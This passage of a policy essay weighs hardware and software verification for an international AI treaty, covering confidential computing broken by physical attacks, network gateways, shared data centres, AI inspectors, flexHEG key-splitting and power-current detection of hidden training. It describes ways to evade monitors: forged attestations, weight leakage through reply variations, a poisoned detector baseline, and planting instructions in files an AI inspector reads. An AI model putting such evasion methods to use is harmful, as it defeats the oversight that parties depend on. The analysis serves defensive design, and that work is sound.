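Confidential computing is a more worrying case, because chips that offer it are already in data centres and many verification plans rely on it. The processor encrypts the memory it uses, so even the company running the server should be unable to read the data being processed. The processor also issues an attestation, a signed report of which software it has loaded. A chain of certificates links the signature to the manufacturer.

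Nvidia has been extending this protection. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that it did not yet cover work spread across several AI chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that it now also encrypts the links between Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress includes a more robust version of Nvidia's system among the technologies a treaty could use. MIRI suggests running safety tests inside a protected environment, so that a country could not swap in a weaker model for the test. But if someone can forge an attestation, an inspector could receive a correctly signed report about a model that isn't running.

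In 2025 several academic groups showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with a device that cost less than €50. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes breaking the protections on newer Intel and AMD servers with equipment that hobbyists could buy second-hand for under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

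*TEE.fail* describes an attack that extracted keys from Intel processors that Intel's own checks rated as trustworthy and up to date. The researchers could use those keys to sign false attestations. They also passed Nvidia's checks while running work on AI chips with no protection. This required first defeating the Intel processor that works alongside the AI chip, so it does not show that they could read data inside a protected Nvidia chip.

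None of the three companies promised a repair. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), said its protections were not meant to withstand physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no countermeasures. According to Goodin's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), Nvidia said that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduced the risk to its chips, but the researchers had just broken Intel's protections.

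The companies' defence is reasonable when a customer rents servers from a large cloud provider, which guards its buildings well and would lose business if it attacked its own machines. Under a treaty, however, the country that might cheat owns the building and employs the guards. It could take as long as it needed to take a server apart, with a budget far above $1,000. Schneier (2025) argued in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is the threat these features are supposed to resist. The makers disagree in their technical documents but have been less careful in their marketing, where Goodin found Nvidia claiming protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

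### Why the weakness remains

The flaw comes from a design choice that would be expensive to reverse. An early version of Intel's protection, for personal computers, used stronger memory encryption but covered only a few hundred megabytes. Servers needed to protect up to a terabyte, and the stronger encryption would have slowed them too much, so Intel used a weaker form for them. Intel has said it cannot change the encryption in its current processors with an update, according to Chuang and colleagues. A spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of owning the machines.

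Most commercial customers are unlikely to pay for protection against their own cloud provider's engineers, so the makers have had little reason to add it. The security researcher HD Moore told Goodin, "These features keep getting broken, but that doesn't stop vendors from selling them." Nearly a year after the attacks became public, Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, still considered it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

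Customers have turned to stopgaps. Some services accept only processors on an approved list. Intel has released a system that lets an owner certify which machines belong to it, so a bank, say, could refuse to send data to a server run by someone it doesn't know. Sakurai, who works for the confidential-computing company Acompany, proposes a version that also covers other makers' processors and adds only about five milliseconds to a check.

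These certificates would be of little use in a treaty. Sakurai's design relies on the certified organisation to keep attackers away from its machines, but that organisation is the one a treaty inspector would suspect. Timed location checks would not solve the problem either, because locating a chip to within 400 km does not show whether it is in a guarded data centre or a basement.

The 2025 findings are strong evidence that today's confidential computing isn't ready for an agreement between rivals. They are weaker evidence against early research, because the makers had always treated physical attacks as out of scope. The danger is that governments might use a feature designed for commercial customers for a much harder job because it is already in the chips. They would be especially tempted to do that if they had prepared nothing else.

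### What waiting locks in

While governments wait, manufacturers keep selling chips without secure verification features, and buyers keep those chips for years. Baker and colleagues warn that an agreement relying on on-chip checks might require countries to replace insecure chips. The cost of replacing them depends on how early secure chips go on sale.

Suppose a country has five million AI chips, buys a million new ones each year and uses each for five years. It signs an agreement at the start of 2033. If secure chips went on sale at the start of 2029, it has one million insecure chips left, and replacing them at $30,000 each costs $30 billion. If secure chips went on sale at the start of 2032, it has four million left, and replacing them costs $120 billion.

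That comparison assumes the 2029 design works. If it proves as weak as the features that researchers broke in 2025, the country has to replace all five million chips for $150 billion. Let *w* be the chance that the early design works, and assume that the 2032 design certainly does. The expected cost of starting early is then

*w* × $30 billion + (1 − *w*) × $150 billion

This is less than $120 billion whenever *w* is above 25%, so on replacement costs alone, even a fairly doubtful early design could be worth selling. But the calculation assumes that someone discovers the flaw in time. If nobody does, the country's rival might rely on those chips for years while a forbidden training run goes ahead, and the harm could far exceed the price of new chips.

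Waiting would also do much less harm if inspectors could rely on off-chip devices. Baker and colleagues say some of these would work even with insecure chips. A country with good off-chip devices might not need to replace millions of chips when it signed an agreement. The older chips are therefore a strong reason to develop off-chip tools early, but a weaker reason to rush a new feature into every chip.

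Tools built in a crisis would probably have more flaws than tools built earlier. The NSA rushed the Clipper chip, and outside experts could not properly examine its encryption method before the launch because the agency kept it secret. Governments that ordered a verification system after an AI disaster would be under even more pressure to install the first one that seemed to work.

Public testing is the best remedy for this. In the 2025 studies, a few academics with cheap equipment exposed weaknesses in products from some of the world's largest chip companies. The Institute for Progress compares verification to software security, in which developers must keep improving their safeguards as attackers find new ways round them. Its proposed testbeds and adversarial contest would allow this testing and improvement to happen before a treaty depended on the results.

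One round of testing is unlikely to be enough. In 2024 the team at KU Leuven published an earlier attack called BadRAM, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The following year the researchers bypassed the protections again by exploiting the underlying hardware. A verification device that survived one public contest could fail in the same way.

The timing of the tests also matters. Academics broke the server protections after the chips were on sale, when the makers could no longer change the hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose flexHEG, a secure processor that would check an AI chip's work. They want its whole design to be open source, which would let outsiders look for faults before production. They accept that early versions may have to compromise on security, but still want intensive research to begin as soon as possible. These positions are compatible as long as the weak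 early versions stay in testbeds.

### Where on the ladder the risk becomes serious

Of the four stages of building early, laboratory research and pilots carry little risk of lock-in because little equipment depends on them. Researchers may become attached to a method, and funders may favour methods that already have working demonstrations, but neither effect is hard to overcome.

The risk becomes serious at the third stage, when manufacturers put a new verification feature into chips that they sell in large numbers. A flaw may do no harm while the feature is dormant. But by the time governments want an agreement, millions of chips will already contain the feature, and negotiators may accept a design that they would have rejected if they were starting from scratch.

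| Stage | How to correct a serious flaw | What makes people keep the old design |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | Change the prototype | Researchers' and funders' preferences |
| Test racks and pilots | Replace the devices on a few racks | Money and time already spent |
| Dormant features in chips on sale | Update the software if that is enough, otherwise design and sell new chips | Millions of chips that already have the feature |
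| Features that a law or contract requires | The same, and possibly change the law or contract | Companies and officials who depend on the rule |

The third stage is riskier for some features than for others. Better protection for a chip's secret key would be useful to ordinary customers and for several kinds of verification, so manufacturers would lose little by including it even if no treaty followed. Adding a circuit that can run only one kind of check is much riskier.

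Flaws are much cheaper to fix in off-chip devices than in chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, eight to a server, and a network recorder on each of its 1,250 servers. If the recorders cost $2,000 each, replacing them all would cost $2.5 million. Replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $300 million, and the manufacturer would first have to design better ones.

Project Vela is a good precedent for building replaceable instruments early. The Pentagon's research agency began the project in 1959 to find ways of detecting nuclear tests, and the first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, days after the partial test ban came into force. The United States could later launch better satellites without asking the Soviet Union to change anything. The Institute for Progress cites Vela as a model for a government programme on AI verification. However, AI inspectors would need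 far more cooperation, because their devices have to go inside the other country's data centres.

That need for cooperation could lock in even a removable device. Each side would want to take a new model of recorder apart before accepting it, which might take months, and a government exploiting a flaw in the old model could keep finding reasons to object to the new one. Baker and colleagues also note that the strongest network recorders would require redesigned hardware around the chips, which would make them slower and more expensive to replace than a simple meter. Negotiators could reduce the problem if the treaty specified what a check has to prove and left the choice of device to a technical annex with a fixed review date.

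## Can the mechanisms be limited to narrow, privacy-preserving functions?

Much of the harm that critics expect comes from tools that collect more than a treaty needs, or that can stop chips as well as watch them. Several research groups have designed narrower tools. Amodo calls this approach "structured transparency". The two sides agree on a short list of claims to check, and the developer keeps everything else private, including its models and its customers' data. Some devices are built so that they cannot do more than their job. For other devices, the limits have to come from laws, treaties or shared control.

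### Devices with one job

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a detailed plan for its Secure Gateway Device, the tap on a data centre's outside connections mentioned earlier. The check would have four steps:

1. The device computes a hash, the short string used in a cryptographic commitment, for each batch of data that enters or leaves.
2. It sends the inspector only the hashes. An optical splitter, a simple part with no software, gives the owner a copy of the same signal, so the owner can confirm that nothing else goes out.
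3. The owner stores the original data.
4. The inspector later picks hashes at random. The owner submits the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the computations.

If the owner has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record. The number of checks needed stays the same however much traffic the site handles.

Nobody can update a splitter to do something new. Harack and colleagues add that narrow devices don't need the most advanced chips, so rival countries could make them together in an older chip factory, or test them without damaging them. Testing an AI chip without damage is much harder, because examining its whole structure destroys it.

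The gateway protects developers from inspectors, but it could reduce their customers' privacy. To answer later challenges, the owner has to keep everything the gateway has hashed, including people's prompts and the model's replies, for as long as the agreement requires. A company that would otherwise delete conversations after a month might have to keep them for years. Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring inspectors to choose their samples within a few days, so that the owner could then delete the rest.

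The gateway also alters the traffic it monitors. An owner could hide messages in the timing of the traffic or in the technical labels attached to it, so the device rewrites some of those labels and releases the data on a fixed schedule. A fault or sabotage could therefore cut the data centre off from its customers, although the chips would keep running.

Some secrets could still get out through the model's replies, because an owner could hide information in the small differences that must be allowed between a reply and its rerun. The paper estimates that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 million bits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes the owner controls every reply, and software that makes results exactly repeatable could prevent most of the leakage. But the gateway cannot detect a secretly trained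 model that stays and does useful work inside the data centre.

### A data centre that both sides control

The reruns need a place where the inspector can trust the result and the owner can trust that nobody copies the data. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre for this, which the parties would build, guard and inspect together. The site would first confirm that the owner's data matches the strings recorded earlier. Agreed software would then test whether the work followed the rules, and the site would release only "compliant" or "not compliant". The strings could come from network devices or from confidential computing, the chip feature whose protections academics broke in 2025.

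No inspector would need to see the data, which removes the easiest way to steal it. The remaining danger is that an inspecting country could use its questions to extract secrets. It may want to keep some tests secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass them, but a secret test could measure something other than what the country claims. For example, a test presented as measuring knowledge of biological weapons could really check whether the model has learned the other country's submarine designs, and even a one-word result would reveal a military secret. The Oxford report suggests developing ways to test the tests, while accepting that these may never be perfect. A treaty could also limit how many questions each side may ask.

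Neither side would want to rely on the other's chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes repeating computations and comparing the results, so that both sides need to trust only simple analogue parts that they can inspect. For example, each country could supply some of the machines, and all of them would run the same check. Differing results would reveal a fault or cheating, provided that the software had already accounted for the small differences between makes of chip.

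The host country could seize the site if the agreement collapsed, so its location would be hard to negotiate. Armed forces might refuse to send their data there at all. For military use, Harack and colleagues want research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check and monitor even after the owner moved them to an undisclosed place.

Results will also sometimes be unclear, and the parties may then want people to look at the evidence. This brings back the problem of inspectors seeing secrets, and a government that wanted to spy could claim that many results were unclear.

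### AI inspectors with an agreed scope

Fixed tests suit precise rules, such as a limit on the amount of computing. Other rules require someone to read code or documents and judge what a project is for. The Institute for Progress suggests giving this job to a trusted AI system, which would reveal as little as possible in its answer, for example "the agreement was not breached". The operators would then wipe its memory, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

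*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* describes a way to set the inspector's questions in advance. AI companies already monitor conversations for dangerous uses, and customers cannot check whether the monitoring goes further than the company says. Under the protocol, both parties sign a plan, and an open-source AI model carries it out inside protected hardware. The model never evaluates questions outside the plan, and both parties must sign again to change it.

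*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* presents this as a compromise for customers who want an AI company to keep none of their data. The company could still monitor for safety, but only for agreed purposes.

The two-signature plan addresses function creep more directly than any other technical proposal. Without it, Nvidia could make its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for foreign cloud companies without their consent. Under the plan, the software would not take on a new task until each customer signed. But Nvidia could still refuse to sell chips to customers who didn't sign, so the plan gives real protection only to customers who can do without those chips.

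It also relies on the kind of protected hardware that researchers have broken. The inspected party may be able to manipulate the AI, for example by planting instructions in the files it reads. The Institute for Progress expects a "constant cat-and-mouse game" and recommends comparing the AI's answers with other evidence.

Sometimes an inspector doesn't need to read users' conversations with an AI. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* calls the choice between verification and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy". A company could prove that every request passes through required access controls, safety filters and logs. The inspector would learn that the filters were running, but not whether they worked or what people asked.

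### Flexible hardware and control of updates

The secure processor in a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) could be used only for verification, without controlling the AI chip beside it. It would issue signed receipts for the chip's work. Other processors could add the receipts together and report only the conclusion, for example that a model's training stayed below a limit.

The receipts could also help prove that something did not happen, such as the training of a large model. The data centre's owner would produce receipts for all its other work. If they covered 98% of what the chips could have computed in a month, a hidden project could have used at most the other 2%. However, the receipts would not reveal the purpose of the work. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip cannot detect whether a user searching for security flaws wants to repair them or exploit them.

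Updates to the processor's rules would let governments respond to new dangers without replacing millions of chips. But a buyer could accept the device as a simple counter, and a later update could make it report the chip's location or require a licence.

David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEGs, originally wanted each set of rules to restrict later ones, so that no update could add a duty to report to the authorities. In their 2025 report, Dalrymple and his co-authors concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions. The designers would have to define a "backdoor" or a "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one in any future update. The software that checks for these would be permanent, so they would also have to get it right the first time. Even if they managed both, the people with power over the rules might not agree to limit that power.

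The report acknowledges that a worldwide system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". To protect privacy, it favors using the devices mainly for verification and not forcing updates on anyone. It argues that devices limited to verification would give states no new coercive power, and that a determined state can already conduct comprehensive surveillance. This argument is convincing for remote shutdowns but less so for surveillance, because governments may do more of it when it becomes cheaper.

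*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains that without forced updates, owners would install an update only if it gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten. Nobody could make owners fix a security flaw either, even one they were using to cheat. Designers therefore have to choose between a device that can adapt to new dangers and one that buyers can trust to stay limited to narrow functions.

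### Splitting the keys

If a device does accept updates, several parties can share the power to approve them. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, every member of a small group of major states or blocs has to sign each update. Each update expires after a limited time, such as three months, so that nobody can keep using old rules. If the group cannot agree on a replacement, a majority can extend the current version. The table shows why the scheme needs so many parts.

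| Rule | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver must sign an update | One state widening the device's functions | One state can block an urgent repair |
| Updates expire | Owners keeping outdated rules | If approvers disagree, every chip could stop |
| A majority can extend the current version | One state stopping everyone's chips | States could secretly extend old, looser rules for their own chips |
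| Seven votes out of ten are enough for an update | One state blocking every change | Seven votes can impose a rule on the other three |

Under the last rule, a country needs four votes to be sure of blocking an update that would harm it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes for a veto. Smaller countries would have to form a bloc or accept the others' decisions. Splitting the keys between the United States and China would stop either from acting alone, but the two could still agree on rules that prevent all other countries from training advanced models.

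As a further safeguard, chips could always allow small computations, even after their permission for larger ones had expired. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights. The safeguard would keep many ordinary services running during a dispute, but they think it would be very difficult to build into early versions.

Rival blocs could also share control of the hardware. Each would make its own secure processor, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. This might raise the cost of the security equipment from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. But either bloc could then disable the chips by making its processor give a wrong output. Shared control is much safer if the device can only take measurements, because a disagreement could then lead to an inspection instead of a shutdown.

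### Limits in law and organisation

Governments could also pass laws limiting what they and chip companies may do. The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act only clarifies that the Act itself does not require a kill switch. A stronger law would forbid companies from building remote disabling into exported chips and forbid officials from requesting it. Buyers would still need a way to check a chip's software, because they could not otherwise easily tell whether the chip complied.

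An expiry date would make legislators vote to keep a monitoring requirement, instead of leaving opponents to get it repealed. Legislators might still renew it routinely, especially once officials relied on the data. Negotiators could also build expiry into the equipment by giving a recorder a signing key that lasts two years. When the key expired, inspectors would stop accepting the recorder's readings, but the data centre would keep working. This is far less dangerous than an expiring chip licence, which would stop the data centre.

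Separate offices would not be enough to keep verification apart from export enforcement. A law could prohibit officials from using data from verification pilots to investigate smuggling or refuse export licences. Inspectors who found smuggled chips would then have to keep quiet about them, which Congress might not tolerate. Without such a law, though, a Chinese company would be taking a serious risk by joining a pilot.

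The Institute for Progress recognises that US government involvement in the research could reduce foreign confidence in the results. It would prefer other governments to take part or at least see the work, but it thinks speed probably matters more. Putting speed first is reasonable for early experiments on American testbeds, but less so for devices intended for Chinese data centres, because the time saved on development would be wasted if China rejected them.

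Governments could also stop at the pilot stage until they have an agreement. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, recommends something close to this, an incomplete first system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they had the political will. He also wants the legal authorities and precedents for closing those gaps to be in place beforehand, and critics of function creep might find these more worrying than the equipment.

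Allowing only pilots before an agreement would delay some tools much more than others. Governments could wait for a deal before deploying off-chip devices widely, but new chip features spread so slowly that they would be useless in a sudden crisis if they had only been piloted.

### The same check with two designs

Suppose an agreement lets a cluster of 10,000 chips run AI models but not train large ones. The inspecting country could choose a broad or a narrow design for verifying this.

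In a broad design, each chip sends its approximate location and full telemetry to a foreign server, which can also switch the chip off. If each chip sends ten four-byte readings a second, the server receives about 35 gigabytes a day from 10,000 chips.

The narrow design could start with an experiment in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026). Kimpson put a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and measured its current about 200,000 times a second. He then fitted a model to recordings of permitted work so that it would flag anything that looked different. The method needs no examples of forbidden training, so inspectors don't have to predict every way someone might disguise it.

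The system flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also caught all 188 short episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false-alarm rate would be a problem in a large cluster. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day. But because a large training run uses many chips at once, a sealed computer at the site could collect the readings and raise an alarm only if at least 100 chips were flagged at the same moment. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, only about three chips would be falsely flagged at any given time, and chance would almost never produce 100 at once.

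Alarms could coincide for other reasons, such as the owner installing a new model on every chip. Inspectors would then have to record the permitted work again, which would give the owner a chance to cheat. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold could completely hide one kind of disguised training, without causing any false alarms that would warn inspectors. Inspectors would need to verify the recording, perhaps by rerunning the work the owner declared for that half hour.

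The sealed computer would give the other country one yes-or-no answer a day. A gateway could add hashes of the outside traffic, and a neutral data centre could rerun samples of the declared work.

| | Broad design | Narrow design |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the site each day | About 35 gigabytes of readings and the chips' approximate locations | One yes-or-no answer, hashes and the results of sample checks |
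| What the other country learns | Patterns of use, idle capacity and perhaps the type of work | Whether many chips did undeclared work, and the site's exact location |
| What it can do | Stop some or all of the chips | Demand an explanation or an inspection |
| What it can miss | Training by chips that send false readings, and undeclared sites | Training on fewer than 100 chips, training hidden by a corrupted recording, and undeclared sites |
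| Likely worst result of a hack | An attacker stops all 10,000 chips | An attacker hides training, raises false alarms or cuts the outside connection |
| How someone could widen its use | Update the software or keep the data for another purpose | Change the sealed computer or add devices, with access to the site |

The narrow design reveals more about location, because inspectors have to visit the site to install their sensors, but far less about everything else. It also loses little ability to detect hidden runs if the threshold is sensible, since a hidden run on 99 chips could use only about 1% of the cluster's computing power. The threshold would have to fall if better algorithms made runs of that size dangerous.

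The extra data in the broad design also doesn't guarantee better detection. In a study by Rahman and Tajdari that Kimpson cites, a system using readings from the chips' own sensors identified work with 98% accuracy but caught only 43% of training under one disguise. The comparison with Kimpson's results is not quite fair, because Rahman and Tajdari covered nine types of chip while Kimpson tested a single chip known in advance. Kimpson also used a small AI model, and nobody in his tests adjusted a disguise after seeing what the detector caught.

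### Whether narrow tools catch enough

The broad design could stop a forbidden run within seconds. The narrow one only raises an alarm, which governments then have to confirm before deciding what to do. If that takes four weeks, a run planned for 60 days will be nearly half finished. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that AI could do catastrophic harm before any penalty took effect, so the hardware should block violations as well as report them.

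Aarne and Petrie give a reason to prefer verification alone. In their model, two rivals both keep an agreement if

*g* × (1 − *d*) × *v* < 1

Here *g* is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *v* is the chance that the first country to cheat wins the race. If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and a race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, *v* must stay below about 74%.

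If chips are used only to verify compliance, a country that catches its rival cheating can restart its own work immediately, which keeps *v* low. If the chips also enforce the rules, the cheating country may have spent months learning to unlock its chips, while the honest country's chips are still restricted. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that plausible in 2025. Their argument works only if verification detects cheating quickly, so it is a reason to fund better detection before anyone builds chips that enforce the rules.

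Several narrow checks could also cover one another's weaknesses. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent kinds of evidence, including chip features, network taps, power sensors and whistleblowers. If three independent checks each had a 60% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 94%. The figure would be lower if one trick could defeat two of them. Each added check reveals a little more information, so a treaty that combined many narrow checks could be as intrusive as one that relied on a broad check.

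Some rules may be impossible to verify even in principle. The Institute for Progress gives the example of allowing reinforcement learning only when its aim is to make AI safer. Narrow tools are better suited to limits on measurable quantities, such as the size of a training run, so governments that rely on these tools will have fewer kinds of agreement to choose from.

### Whether the limits would be believed, and whether they would last

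Beijing has little reason to believe an American promise that a device does only one thing. It could believe its own engineers if they had helped make the device and taken samples apart. But random sampling can easily miss a single altered device, and one might be enough to steal a valuable model. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on one device in every thousand, which would have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Joint production and shielded rooms would therefore matter more than sampling for any device that handles a model's weights.

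A later government could repeal any of the legal limits. The harm would depend on the equipment already in place. If data centres contained only power sensors, a government wanting to disable foreign chips would have to design a new mechanism and get it into those chips, which would take years and give buyers time to react. If the chips already contained secure processors that accepted compulsory updates, the same government might need only a few weeks and the necessary signatures.

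Stored data is harder to protect from a change in the law. A government could order companies in its country to hand over the conversations they had kept for inspectors, without altering any device. Deleting the data soon after each check would leave less for the government to demand.
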